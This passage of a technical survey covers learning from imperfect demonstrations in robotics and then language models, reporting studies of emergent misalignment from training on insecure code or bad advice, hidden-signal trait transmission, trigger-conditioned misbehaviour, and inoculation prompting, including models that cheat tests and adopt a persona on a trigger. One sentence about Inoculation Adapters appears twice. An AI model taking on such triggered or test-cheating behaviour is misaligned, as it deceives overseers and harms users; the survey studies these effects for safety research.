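The team found the same trade-off on HalfCheetah, where they tried fixed tolerances of 1, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.000001. When the tolerance was large, the demonstration had almost no influence on training, and when it was too small, final performance suffered. Starting with a small tolerance and letting it grow worked better overall than keeping it fixed, and small changes in the growth rate made little difference.

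But a tolerance that keeps growing cannot serve as a lasting safety limit. At a growth rate of 0.002, it is 7.4 times larger after 1,000 updates. If it starts at 0.001, it passes √2 in fewer than 4,000 updates and from then on excludes nothing. The porters' demonstrations would help a cart learn faster, and it might first learn to reach the ward through the corridors, as they did. But it could later discover the shortcut through the emergency entrance, and the demonstrations would no longer keep it out.

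Stopping the growth would not fully solve this, because the constraint applies to averages. A tolerance of 0.1 allows a policy that otherwise matches the demonstrator to spend at least 7% of its time anywhere. That is harmless when the demonstrations only guide exploration, but it gives weak protection when the policy must stay clear of an emergency entrance.

### Replacing the demonstrator

Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, studied the common practice of cloning demonstrations and then training on reward with a KL penalty toward the clone. They argue that with imperfect demonstrations the penalty restricts exploration too much. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove a bound similar to the one in *PIQL*:

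|J(π) − J(π_E)| ≤ r_max × √(2H × KL),

where J is the average reward per step, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, r_max is the largest absolute reward, H is the number of steps in the task, and KL is the average divergence from π_E over the states that π visits.

But the bound is too loose to explain their experiments. No two policies can differ by more than 2 r_max in average reward. At the smallest divergence the team measured after training, 0.06, the bound already exceeds this maximum for any task longer than 33 steps. The measurements in the table are better evidence. They show how performance changed with the penalty weight, compared with the team's own method, IRPO. Reach is a robot-arm task with negative rewards, and the last column is the success rate at steering a simulated fixed-wing aircraft to a requested orientation.

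| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reach | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 4,967 | 1,673 | −42.7 | 17% |
| Weight 1 | 5,709 | 2,619 | −41.6 | 16% |
| Weight 0.1 | 6,690 | 2,642 | −10.4 | 23% |
| Weight 0.01 | 7,392 | 2,047 | −2.9 | 36% |
| Weight 0.001 | 7,411 | 1,626 | −3.0 | 38% |
| IRPO, second round | 7,678 | 3,045 | −5.3 | 54% |

Loosening the penalty helped on all four tasks, but on Hopper the policy did slightly worse than the clone at a weight of 0.001. Loosening the penalty further, to 0.0001, lowered success on the aircraft task to 27%. There are more good policies far from the demonstrations, but also many more bad ones to search through.

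IRPO improves the demonstrations instead of only adjusting the penalty. It trains a policy to imitate them, trains that policy further on reward with a KL penalty, and records it doing the task. A new recording replaces an old one if it is better, for example because it is shorter. The next round starts with a new policy trained to imitate the updated demonstrations.

IRPO beat every fixed weight on Hopper and the aircraft task. On HalfCheetah, its gain over a fixed weight of 0.001 is within the variation between runs, and on Reach, a fixed weight of 0.01 did better than IRPO. Gong and colleagues' main comparison used a weight of 0.1 for Reach, which understated how well a fixed penalty can do on that task.

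They also found that passing on the recordings worked better than passing on the policy itself. A fresh clone starts out worse than the policy that made the recordings, but it overtakes that policy with further training. They attribute this to *primacy bias*, the tendency of a network to overfit to its earliest experience, which in this case came from the poor demonstrations. The best penalty weight also rose from 0.001 in the first round to 0.1 in later ones, which makes sense because the demonstrator had improved and was worth staying closer to.

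Most of the aircraft demonstrations came from a simple automatic controller, but the team also tried 613 recordings of people steering. Success rose from 29% in the first round to 36% in the second.

IRPO gradually discards the original demonstrations, along with anything they implied about what is allowed. If the reward counts only travel time, a cart may take the shortcut on a few trips during the first round. Those trips are faster, so they replace the porters' trips, and the next clone learns the shortcut as normal behavior. After several rounds, the penalty may keep the cart close to behavior that every porter avoided.

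### Keeping progress and discarding actions

In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) address demonstrations limited by an interface, such as a one-axis joystick. They assume that the person reaches the right goal and acts as well as the interface allows. Their method keeps the recorded states and their order but discards the actions.

The method trains a network f to estimate how close each state is to the goal. In a demonstration of T steps, the state at step t gets the target δ^(T−t), where δ is slightly below 1, so the target rises toward 1 as the demonstration approaches the goal. The robot's reward for each step is the increase in f, so the method does not need a reward from the environment.

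An earlier method that used this reward also trained f toward zero on every state the robot visited by itself. A robot that left the demonstrated path therefore lost reward, even if it had found a shorter one. Li and colleagues instead look for states on the robot's own path where the network's estimate is reliable. They run the network several times with random parts switched off and treat the estimate as reliable if it varies no more than it does on demonstrated states.

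The method then fills in the values between two reliable states. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it four moves later, 10 steps from the goal. The method treats the three unfamiliar states in between as 17.5, 15 and 12.5 steps away. Each of the four moves then counts as 2.5 steps of progress, so the robot learns to prefer the shortcut.

In a small grid world, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and went along the top row and down the last column. The robot could also move diagonally. Of the seven methods compared, only Li and colleagues' found the diagonal path through the middle. In a simulated maze where demonstrators could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, their method always reached the goal, while behavior cloning reached it 12% of the time. On a real WidowX arm, their method completed a pick-up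 task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for behavior cloning.

These gains depend on the assumption that the demonstrators avoided the other routes only because of the interface. If the middle of the grid had been off limits, the recordings would have looked the same and the robot would still have cut through it. Speed raises the same problem. Li and colleagues say that their limits on acceleration mimic real settings where people demonstrate slowly for safety, yet in the maze every action of the trained policy exceeded the demonstrators' limit. The method cannot distinguish restrictions the robot should drop from those it should keep.

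### Searching around a human video

*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) combines a demonstration with a separate safety check. A robot watches one video of a person doing a household task, such as putting a bottle in a refrigerator. The system divides the video into segments that each produce one change, such as an open door, and estimates how the person's body and hand moved. It uses the sequence of changes as goals and the motion as a starting point for its search, but does not have to reproduce the exact path or grip.

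For each segment, the robot samples movements close to the one the person demonstrated. Before it acts, a set of networks predicts whether each movement would cause particular kinds of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip. The team trained these networks in simulation, where failures do no damage. The robot makes the movement with the lowest predicted risk, and a vision-language model checks from the camera image whether the robot has reached the segment's goal.

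If every sampled movement looks unsafe, the robot reverses its last action and tries another. If about 50 such actions make no progress, it goes back to the point where it grasped the object and chooses a different grip. It had to change its grip in six of the seven tasks. In one, the robot first held a saucepan the way the person had, predicted that its arm would hit the edge of the sink, and went back to pick up the pan from above.

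SafeMimic attempted each of seven tasks five times and succeeded in 40% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task. Copying the person's motion directly completed none of the tasks, because the robot's body differs from a person's and the motion estimates contain errors. A human observer judged 0.6% of SafeMimic's actions unsafe, compared with 14.2% when the robot searched without the safety networks.

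That is a large reduction, but the figure is per action. If unsafe actions occurred independently, a run of 100 actions would still have about a 45% chance of including at least one. The networks also cover only the failures that the team listed in advance, and reversing an action cannot undo some failures, such as a dropped glass.

SafeMimic uses the video to determine where the robot searches and simulated failures to limit what it may do there. The robot can therefore depart from the person's motion, but only in some ways. The drawback is that someone has to decide which failures to simulate.

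### Using demonstrated states as goals

LS3 uses states from successful trips as places where a plan may end. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such states as practice goals of increasing difficulty. Its method, Cago, starts each practice run from the initial state of a demonstration and counts how often the robot has come close to each later state. It finds the furthest state that the robot has reached often enough, for example 100 times, and picks a goal near it. If that is state 80 of a 200-step demonstration, the goal comes from states 60 to 100.

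The robot tries to reach this goal, and then a policy cloned from the demonstrations takes over and explores further. Cago uses the resulting data to train a model of the environment. It trains the final policy inside that model with a reward that favors reaching goals in fewer steps, which encourages the robot to skip detours between demonstrated states.

With ten demonstrations per task, Cago pulled a nut off a peg in 80% of simulated attempts, while Dreamer, the algorithm it builds on, succeeded in 2%. The team then made the demonstrations worse by replacing 20% of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. Cago's success rate rose to 96% on the nut task and fell from 99% to 96% on a task that involved pushing a bottle with a stick.

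Duan and colleagues explain that pauses and detours take the demonstrator through more of the task space, which gives the robot more varied goals. The improvement is probably not due to chance, because runs with the original demonstrations and other settings scored between 75% and 82%. But it appeared on only one of the two tasks, and the detours were random. Detours would add much less variety if people repeated the same ones, as they do when they all move a joystick along one axis at a time.

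Cago's exploring policy is trained to imitate the demonstrations, and removing it or replacing it with random movement made learning worse. The demonstrated actions therefore still affect which experiences the robot learns from. The paper's claim that Cago does not imitate the demonstrations is true only of the final policy's objective.

Cago remained effective when 30% or 50% of the recordings were failures, because a failed attempt can still pass through useful states. But if one porter broke the rules by cutting through the emergency entrance, Cago could choose the entrance as a goal and train the cart to get there efficiently.

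In *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026) look for new behavior by steering a policy trained on demonstrations toward actions it would rarely produce, while avoiding ones so unusual that they are probably useless. In their tests, 59% of the steered samples fell in this intermediate range, compared with 5% under ordinary sampling. An optimizer then repairs the resulting movements, and they add those that complete the task to the training data. In simulation, the method produced new ways to grip a can and new sequences for kitchen chores.

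The procedure adds a repaired movement to the data as long as it succeeds at the task, with no other condition. But an action can be rare in demonstrations either because few people thought of it or because most people knew better, as with the drivers who merged dangerously 1% of the time. If a dangerous merge still gets the car onto the highway, the procedure will make it more common.

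## Treating demonstrations as acceptable rather than best

Task success is a weak test of new behavior, because a machine can succeed while doing badly in some respect the test doesn't measure. A stricter test allows any behavior that does at least as well as the demonstrator on every measure that might matter.

This approach treats a demonstration as good enough rather than ideal. Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people facing hard decisions look for an acceptable option instead of the best one, a strategy known as *satisficing*. For example, a porter who delivers medicine in three minutes has shown that three minutes is acceptable, but not that it is the best possible time.

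*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method. The method assumes that each person has private standards, each defined by a cost that must stay below a threshold. These standards can differ between people and change as someone improves or gets tired, and the method doesn't try to learn them.

### Falling short of a demonstration

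The designer lists some measurable costs, such as trip time and the number of jolts, for which lower is always better. *Subdominance* measures how far a learner's trip ξ is from beating a demonstrated trip ξ̃ on all of them by a margin:

subdom(ξ, ξ̃) = Σₖ max{0, αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + 1},

where fₖ is the total of the k-th cost over the trip and 1/αₖ is the margin for that cost. Suppose a porter's trip took 170 seconds with 6 jolts, and the margins are 10 seconds and 1 jolt.

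| Cart's trip | Time term | Jolt term | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 seconds, 4 jolts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 165 seconds, 6 jolts | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 170 seconds, 6 jolts (exact copy) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 seconds, 7 jolts | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 100-second trip scores no better than an exact copy, because saving time cannot make up for an extra jolt.

If the subdominance is zero, the cart did no worse than the porter on any listed cost, so any weighted sum of those costs with nonnegative weights is no higher for the cart's trip than for the porter's. The porter found the original trip acceptable, so the cart's trip must be acceptable too, whatever the porter's weights and thresholds are. This relies on knowing which direction is harmful for each cost, the same assumption that enlarges CoCoRL's region from a triangle to a square.

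### Learning from the best parts

The training algorithm, MinSubFI, uses reinforcement learning to minimize the average subdominance over all demonstrations while adjusting the margins. Once the cart beats a demonstration on some cost by the full margin, that demonstration no longer affects training on that cost. If three porters took 150, 170 and 300 seconds and the cart takes 155, only the 150-second trip still pushes the cart to go faster. The two slower times no longer affect training, and no one has to label them as slow.

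Another version compares short excerpts of trips and trains on the pair with the largest subdominance, so a porter who gets lost for two minutes but takes one corner smoothly can still set the standard for that corner.

Shah and colleagues also prove that if n of the N demonstrations still affect training at the end, the final policy is acceptable, on average, for at least 1 − n/N of new demonstrations. If 30 of 100 demonstrations still matter, that share is 70%. Removing any one of the other 70 would not have changed the policy, so the policy would have met that person's standard even if that demonstration had been left out of training. The proof assumes that new demonstrations come from the same source, that the achievable combinations of costs form a convex set, and that training finds the best policy, which neural network training doesn't ensure.

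The guarantee is also weak when people make different trade-offs. If one porter takes 150 seconds with 8 jolts and another takes 220 seconds with 2, the cart is guaranteed to satisfy both only if it takes at most 150 seconds with at most 2 jolts, which may be impossible.

### Acceptable but unsuccessful policies

Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from a mediocre trained policy. The first number in each cell below measures acceptability, which is how often the policy does at least as well as an unseen demonstration on every cost, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration does. The second number is the average return under the task's true reward. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish it from the demonstrator, and T-REX learns a reward from ranked demonstrations and maximizes it.

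| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | T-REX | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 1 / 116 | 0.19 / 70 | 2.24 / 200 | 0.04 / 199 | 2.64 / 198 |
| Lunar lander | 1 / 113 | 0 / 164 | 0 / 256 | 0 / −171 | 1.03 / 268 |
| Hopper | 1 / 858 | 0 / 671 | 6.40 / 601 | 0 / 1,335 | 1.63 / 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 / 686 | 0 / 1,283 | 3.99 / 1,595 | 0 / 1,017 | 1.93 / 1,591 |
| Walker | 1 / 891 | 8.73 / 526 | 0 / 489 | 0 / 20 | 1.44 / 1,688 |

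MinSubFI is the only method that outdoes the demonstrations on both numbers in every task. On pole balancing, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrator did, which is the kind of result MinSubFI is meant to prevent. However, the ratios don't show the underlying rates. If one demonstration in 50 matches another on every cost, a ratio of 2.64 still means only about one run in 19.

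The two policies with the highest acceptability scores, the cloned walker and GAIL's hopper, earned less reward than the demonstrations. This is probably because costs add up over time, so a robot that falls over early accumulates less cost. Similarly, a hospital cart that crashes after 30 seconds has a very short trip with few jolts. Shah and colleagues saw some policies learn to end the attempt early during training. Their remedy adds a fixed cost for each missing step up to a set length, which in effect makes finishing the task one of the criteria for acceptability.

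In another variant, a network learned the costs from comparisons between acceptable and unacceptable demonstrations. This variant had the highest return of any method on the walker task, 2,592. On the lunar lander task it had the highest acceptability, 2.24, but an average return of −269, so a policy can meet the listed standards more often than the demonstrators and still fail at the task.

The team also collected lunar lander demonstrations from non-experts using an Xbox controller. One version of MinSubFI averaged 193, while the players averaged 173 and every competing method averaged below zero. But the other four versions, including both that used excerpts, scored between −487 and 6. The lander also started with the same push over the same terrain every time, so this is limited evidence that the method copes with flaws in human demonstrations.

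### Declaring how bad a demonstrator may be

The 2026 method of Kim and colleagues doesn't need a list of costs. An engineer declares how far a demonstrator's return may fall short of the best return, and the method discards every reward under which the shortfall would exceed that limit.

Suppose the cart makes a single choice between corridors A and B, and the two rewards add up to 1. The true rewards are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. A porter who always takes A falls 0.2 short of the best choice. Declaring 0.2 as the limit on that shortfall rules out every reward above 0.6 for B. Another porter takes B nine times in ten and falls short by 0.02 on average. Declaring 0.02 as the limit for this porter rules out every reward below about 0.49 for B. Under any remaining reward, B is either better than A or at most 0.022 worse.

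Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of surviving rewards can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator would fall short by more than the declared limit under some surviving reward. A demonstrator who behaves like the earlier ones and has a generous limit rules out no further rewards.

No amount of data can identify a single true reward, because a reward that assigns the same value to everything always fits the data. Kim and colleagues pursue a weaker goal, which is for the truly best policy to be optimal or nearly optimal under every reward that fits. They prove that this happens in two situations.

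- **Some mixture of demonstrators is close to optimal.** Under any surviving reward, the best policy falls short by at most the distance between its occupancy measure and the mixture's, plus the mixture's average declared limit. In the corridor example this gives 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22, ten times the actual figure.
- **The demonstrators have different strengths.** None has to be close to optimal. But for every reward that clearly undervalues the best policy, some demonstrator must fall short by more than the declared limit. The limits therefore have to be close to the true shortfalls.

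The team tested the second situation in a grid with 20 teleporting portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Under the learned reward, the best policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. A maximum-likelihood method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Every demonstrator had the same declared limit of 0.1, so the method didn't need precise individual figures in this test.

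In another test, five simulated demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and the team trained a small language model to score answers. The model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-likelihood method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

All of this assumes that the declared limits are not too low. If the engineer wrongly declares that the porter who always takes A is flawless, only rewards between 0.49 and 0.5 for B survive. This rules out the true reward, and the cart learns that A is at least as good as B. The mistake goes undetected because a reward that is the same for everything satisfies any set of limits, so the limits can never contradict each other. A limit that is too high is less harmful but rules out fewer rewards. With a limit of 0.5 for the second porter, rewards as low as 0.22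 for B survive.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation test. But this requires an independent way to measure good performance, which the engineer often lacks.

### Actions the person could have meant

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, apply the idea of acceptability to single actions. Their method, Counter-BC, assumes that people aim for the right action and miss. It replaces each recorded action a with the set C(s, a) of all actions within a distance Δ of it, and trains the policy π to minimize

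−Σ π̂(a′|s) ln π(a′|s),

summed over the recorded steps and over the actions a′ in each set. Here π̂ is the policy's own distribution, rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. The loss is low when the policy confidently picks some action in the set, even if it isn't the recorded one.

Suppose three people at nearly the same spot steer by −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, where negative numbers mean left. With Δ = 0.4, any steering value between 0 and 0.1 lies in all three sets, so the policy can learn to steer within that range. A cloned policy would steer by a similar amount on average, about 0.07, but it would also learn the variation among the demonstrations and keep swerving.

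Counter-BC is ordinary cloning when Δ = 0. If Δ is very large, any consistent behavior fits, whatever the recordings contain. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 when the largest possible action has size 1, with higher values for less skilled teachers. They found that too large a value can make the method perform worse than cloning.

In their user study, 20 people used a joystick to make a robot arm hit an air hockey puck. Each person practiced for two to five minutes and then recorded two minutes of play, including misses and off-center hits. The researchers pooled the recordings and drew random samples of 200 to 3,200 steps, or 10 to 160 seconds of play. They retrained each of four algorithms ten times at each of five sample sizes, for 50 trials per algorithm.

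Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than cloning and two cloning variants designed for imperfect data, and it needed less time per hit. It also moved the arm less per hit than cloning and one of the variants. The other variant did about as well on that measure, but mostly because it barely moved. The participants supplied data but didn't judge the robots, so the study doesn't show that the robot recovered what each person meant to do.

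Counter-BC corrects errors on which people disagree, but not habits they share, such as moving a joystick along one axis at a time. People can also disagree legitimately, as when some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to settle on one side, but it could instead steer into the obstacle. If half the people steer 0.3 to the left and half steer 0.3 to the right, then with Δ = 0.4 the only actions in every set are those between −0.1 and 0.1, which are nearly straight ahead.

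### A measure that nobody listed

The three methods make different assumptions. MinSubFI assumes that people produced an acceptable result. A bad demonstration usually does little harm because the learner soon beats it, but one that is excellent on a single measure continues to influence the learner. If a reckless porter takes 90 seconds by cutting through the emergency entrance, that time becomes a standard the cart may be able to meet only by taking the same shortcut. Kim and colleagues' method relies on the engineer's estimate of how far each person fell short. Counter-BC assumes that everyone was attempting the same thing and came close at every step.

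They also differ in how they handle a concern the designer overlooked. Suppose porters slow down when passing a ward where patients are sleeping, but the designer hasn't thought about noise.

MinSubFI does not protect against a cart speeding past the ward. Such a cart has a shorter trip than in the demonstrations and, if it drives smoothly, no more jolts, so its subdominance can be zero. Li and colleagues' method for learning from constrained demonstrators has the same weakness, since it also treats slowness as something to overcome.

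The outcome of Kim and colleagues' method depends on how the designer describes the situation. If the description omits speed and noise, no candidate reward can penalize a noisy trip. If it includes them, both rewards that penalize noise and rewards that don't can remain candidates. The method then chooses the remaining reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a deliberately poor baseline policy. If the baseline is as quiet as the porters, this comparison doesn't favor a reward that penalizes noise. An engineer who regards the porters' slowness as a fault will also declare generous limits, which leaves more rewards for speed among the candidates.

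Counter-BC preserves the porters' caution best, because it keeps the cart's speed near theirs and its loss doesn't favor going faster. This protection is loose, since Δ = 0.4 means that a porter who drove at 30% of top speed could have meant 70%. Counter-BC also preserves habits that serve no purpose. If the porters slow down just as much past an empty ward, the cart will too.

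## Separating permitted from forbidden behavior in human text and agent records

Human writing can serve as a set of demonstrations, although most writers never meant to teach a machine anything. They write with all sorts of aims, whereas people who demonstrate a task for a robot are usually trying to do it properly. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. A document is then a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a language model is a policy. For a language agent, which acts through tools such as a browser or a terminal, the records can also include clicks, commands and emails.

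### What text leaves out

Constraint inference assumes that the demonstrators obeyed the rules, but people writing on the web often break them with lies, abuse and bad medical advice. CoCoRL treats every mixture of demonstrations as safe, so it would put all of this inside its permissible region. A single recorded lie would also keep Scobee and Sastry's method from inferring a rule against lying.

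CoCoRL can handle demonstrators with different, unknown aims, but only if they all respect the same limits, and a novelist, a salesperson and a doctor don't. A threat that is harmless in a thriller is criminal in a letter to a neighbor, so the state would have to include who is writing to whom and why, which is often unclear from the text.

Text also rarely records consequences. An offline algorithm can learn to avoid a dangerous merge if the recordings show what happened next. But a forum post that recommends the wrong dose of a drug doesn't show what happened to anyone who took it.

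More text does not solve these problems. Suppose 5% of the replies on a forum are insults. The forum may allow insults, or it may forbid them and have members who break the rule. The replies would look the same either way, so no method can determine which is true from the replies alone. Frequency doesn't show what is acceptable either, since a medical myth can be far more common than its correction.

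Text has one advantage over robot recordings because people also write about rules. Moderators explain why they removed a post, judges explain verdicts, and bystanders object to insults. A language model can learn from these statements to label other text, but they contradict each other, so somebody has to decide which ones to use. The nearest equivalent of a safe demonstration is therefore a piece of text that a person or a trained model has labeled acceptable in its context.

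### Narrow flaws with broad effects

In robotics, a bad demonstration usually loosens only the limits it violates. A demonstration of reckless driving, for example, expands the region CoCoRL permits toward speeding and close following but doesn't change the other limits. In language models, a bad demonstration can affect behavior well beyond what it shows.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results. Training on secure code had no such effect. In the original tests, training on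 the same insecure code also had no such effect when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The effect of training therefore depended on the request as well as the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers made it slightly more so. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

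Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, its initial training on a large amount of text, and some of these characters are villains. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the villain character and makes its other behavior more likely too. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this direction made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

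All of this bad data came from language models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) tested whether human writing has the same effect. The researchers searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated similar features. Many were about villains or domination, and others were sarcastic or mocking. The researchers turned the highest-scoring documents into answers to matching questions and trained three models on them. The most misaligned of the three gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model instead wrote new training questions and answers on the same themes, misalignment reached 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent.

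These rates correspond to 11 and 26 answers out of 240, so both are uncertain. The difference may come from the style of a direct answer or from the language model's phrasing, and the experiment can't separate the two. Still, Wang and colleagues also found that human data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Flawed human text may therefore do less damage than flawed model-written text, at least in fine-tuning.

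### Why removing or diluting bad examples may not be enough

Bad examples can be hard to recognize, which makes them hard to delete. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that wrote only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the worst ones vary from model to model.

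Mixing in good examples helps less than it seems to, because it can confine misalignment to certain contexts instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. It was still 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

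In another dataset, 20% of the recipes were poisonous, and all of these were for fish. A model trained on it behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that this separation doesn't require good examples. A model trained only on bad medical advice accompanied by a trigger gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

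A limit that fails only in certain contexts is hard to check, because the model can pass every standard test. Later training on good data has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 good conversations, but the coding prompt still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with zero for the original model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that fast recovery in its experiments was largely an artifact of differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers removed those differences, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

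Many of these percentages come from only eight questions, with another language model judging the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a broader test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They applied it to eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behavior could misbehave in quite different ways.

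### Asking for the bad behavior during training

If a model adopts a villain's character because that best explains the bad answers in its training examples, giving it another explanation should make this less likely. *Inoculation prompting* does this by including an instruction in the training examples that explicitly asks for the bad behavior, then leaving it out when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" came before every example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and broad misalignment fell sharply in all three.

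The team suggests that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaw had no effect, which supports this explanation. The instruction that did mention the flaw limited how far it spread, but the models still showed the narrow flaw, such as writing insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on four other problems, in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, every training answer was a program that cheated by passing only the test shown in the question. The model wrote correct programs more often after training if each training prompt included an instruction to cheat. With two of the four instructions tested, it also did better than before training, so it could still learn correct Python from the cheating programs.

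Another of their datasets contained 24,000 human-written Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions made the model's replies less harassing than adding a safety instruction only at test time, and the replies became slightly more persuasive. This is close to what an engineer would want from flawed demonstrations, which is for the model to learn the skill without the abuse.

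The method depends heavily on wording. In a test on flattery, an instruction to behave as though the user's solution were right became much less effective when only the verb was changed, from "behave" to "respond". Instructions that produced the bad behavior in the untrained model generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to produce bad medical advice, perhaps because the untrained model refused to give it.

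*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to produce bad medical advice, perhaps because the untrained model refused to give it.

The instruction can also become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, hidden among 3,000 ordinary examples. The model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those facts. Most of the models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often set off the behavior.

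Inoculation therefore in effect labels the bad demonstrations as behavior that somebody asked for. The model still learns the behavior, however, and it is hard to predict which prompts the model will treat as requests for it.

### Keeping bad text and marking it

Developers can also label text during pretraining. Korbak and colleagues introduced conditional pretraining in 2023. They had an automatic scorer rate each stretch of text, placed a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it, and later had the model write after the "good" marker. By Bayes' rule, the model then aims to reproduce

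P(text | good) = P(good | text) × P(text) / P(good).

Suppose 60% of the answers to a medical question repeat a myth and 40% are correct. The scorer marks 90% of the myths as bad, but also 10% of the correct answers. The answers marked good then include myths that make up 6% of all answers and correct answers that make up 36%, so a model that imitates them repeats the myth about 14% of the time. Because the model still imitates the good answers, it also copies every habit that the scorer doesn't measure. If half of the good answers ramble, so will half of the model's.

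Deleting the text marked "bad" would leave the same 14%. If the text is kept, the model can learn to recognize what it should avoid, much as an offline algorithm benefits from recorded accidents. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which pretraining on more toxic text made models easier to detoxify later.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses its marker more like a limit. The developers insert a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, equal to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text, so the model learns to predict the warning wherever text is becoming unsafe. When the model writes, Safe Beam Search keeps several possible continuations and avoids those likely to lead to the warning. A developer could rank the remaining continuations by any measure of quality, so the unsafe text would restrict what the model writes without making it imitate the style of the safe text.

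Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal data and sexual or similar content before pretraining, then training separately for safety. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists filtering, adding safe examples and annotating toxic text as complementary strategies. Vetter and colleagues cite several projects from 2026 that filter pretraining text or add curated examples of good behavior partway through training.

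The inoculation results suggest a risk for marked text too. A prompt that resembles the "bad" marker, or the text that usually surrounds marked passages, might bring the behavior back. Filtering avoids this problem, but only for the text the filter catches.

### A safe region inside the model

Chen and colleagues apply CoCoRL's geometry to a language model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Their method, Safety Polytope (SaP), passes the representation through a small network to get a list of features f, and calls the text safe if

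φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

Each inequality is a flat boundary, or *facet*, with learned weights φₖ and a learned threshold ξₖ. Together the facets enclose a convex region.

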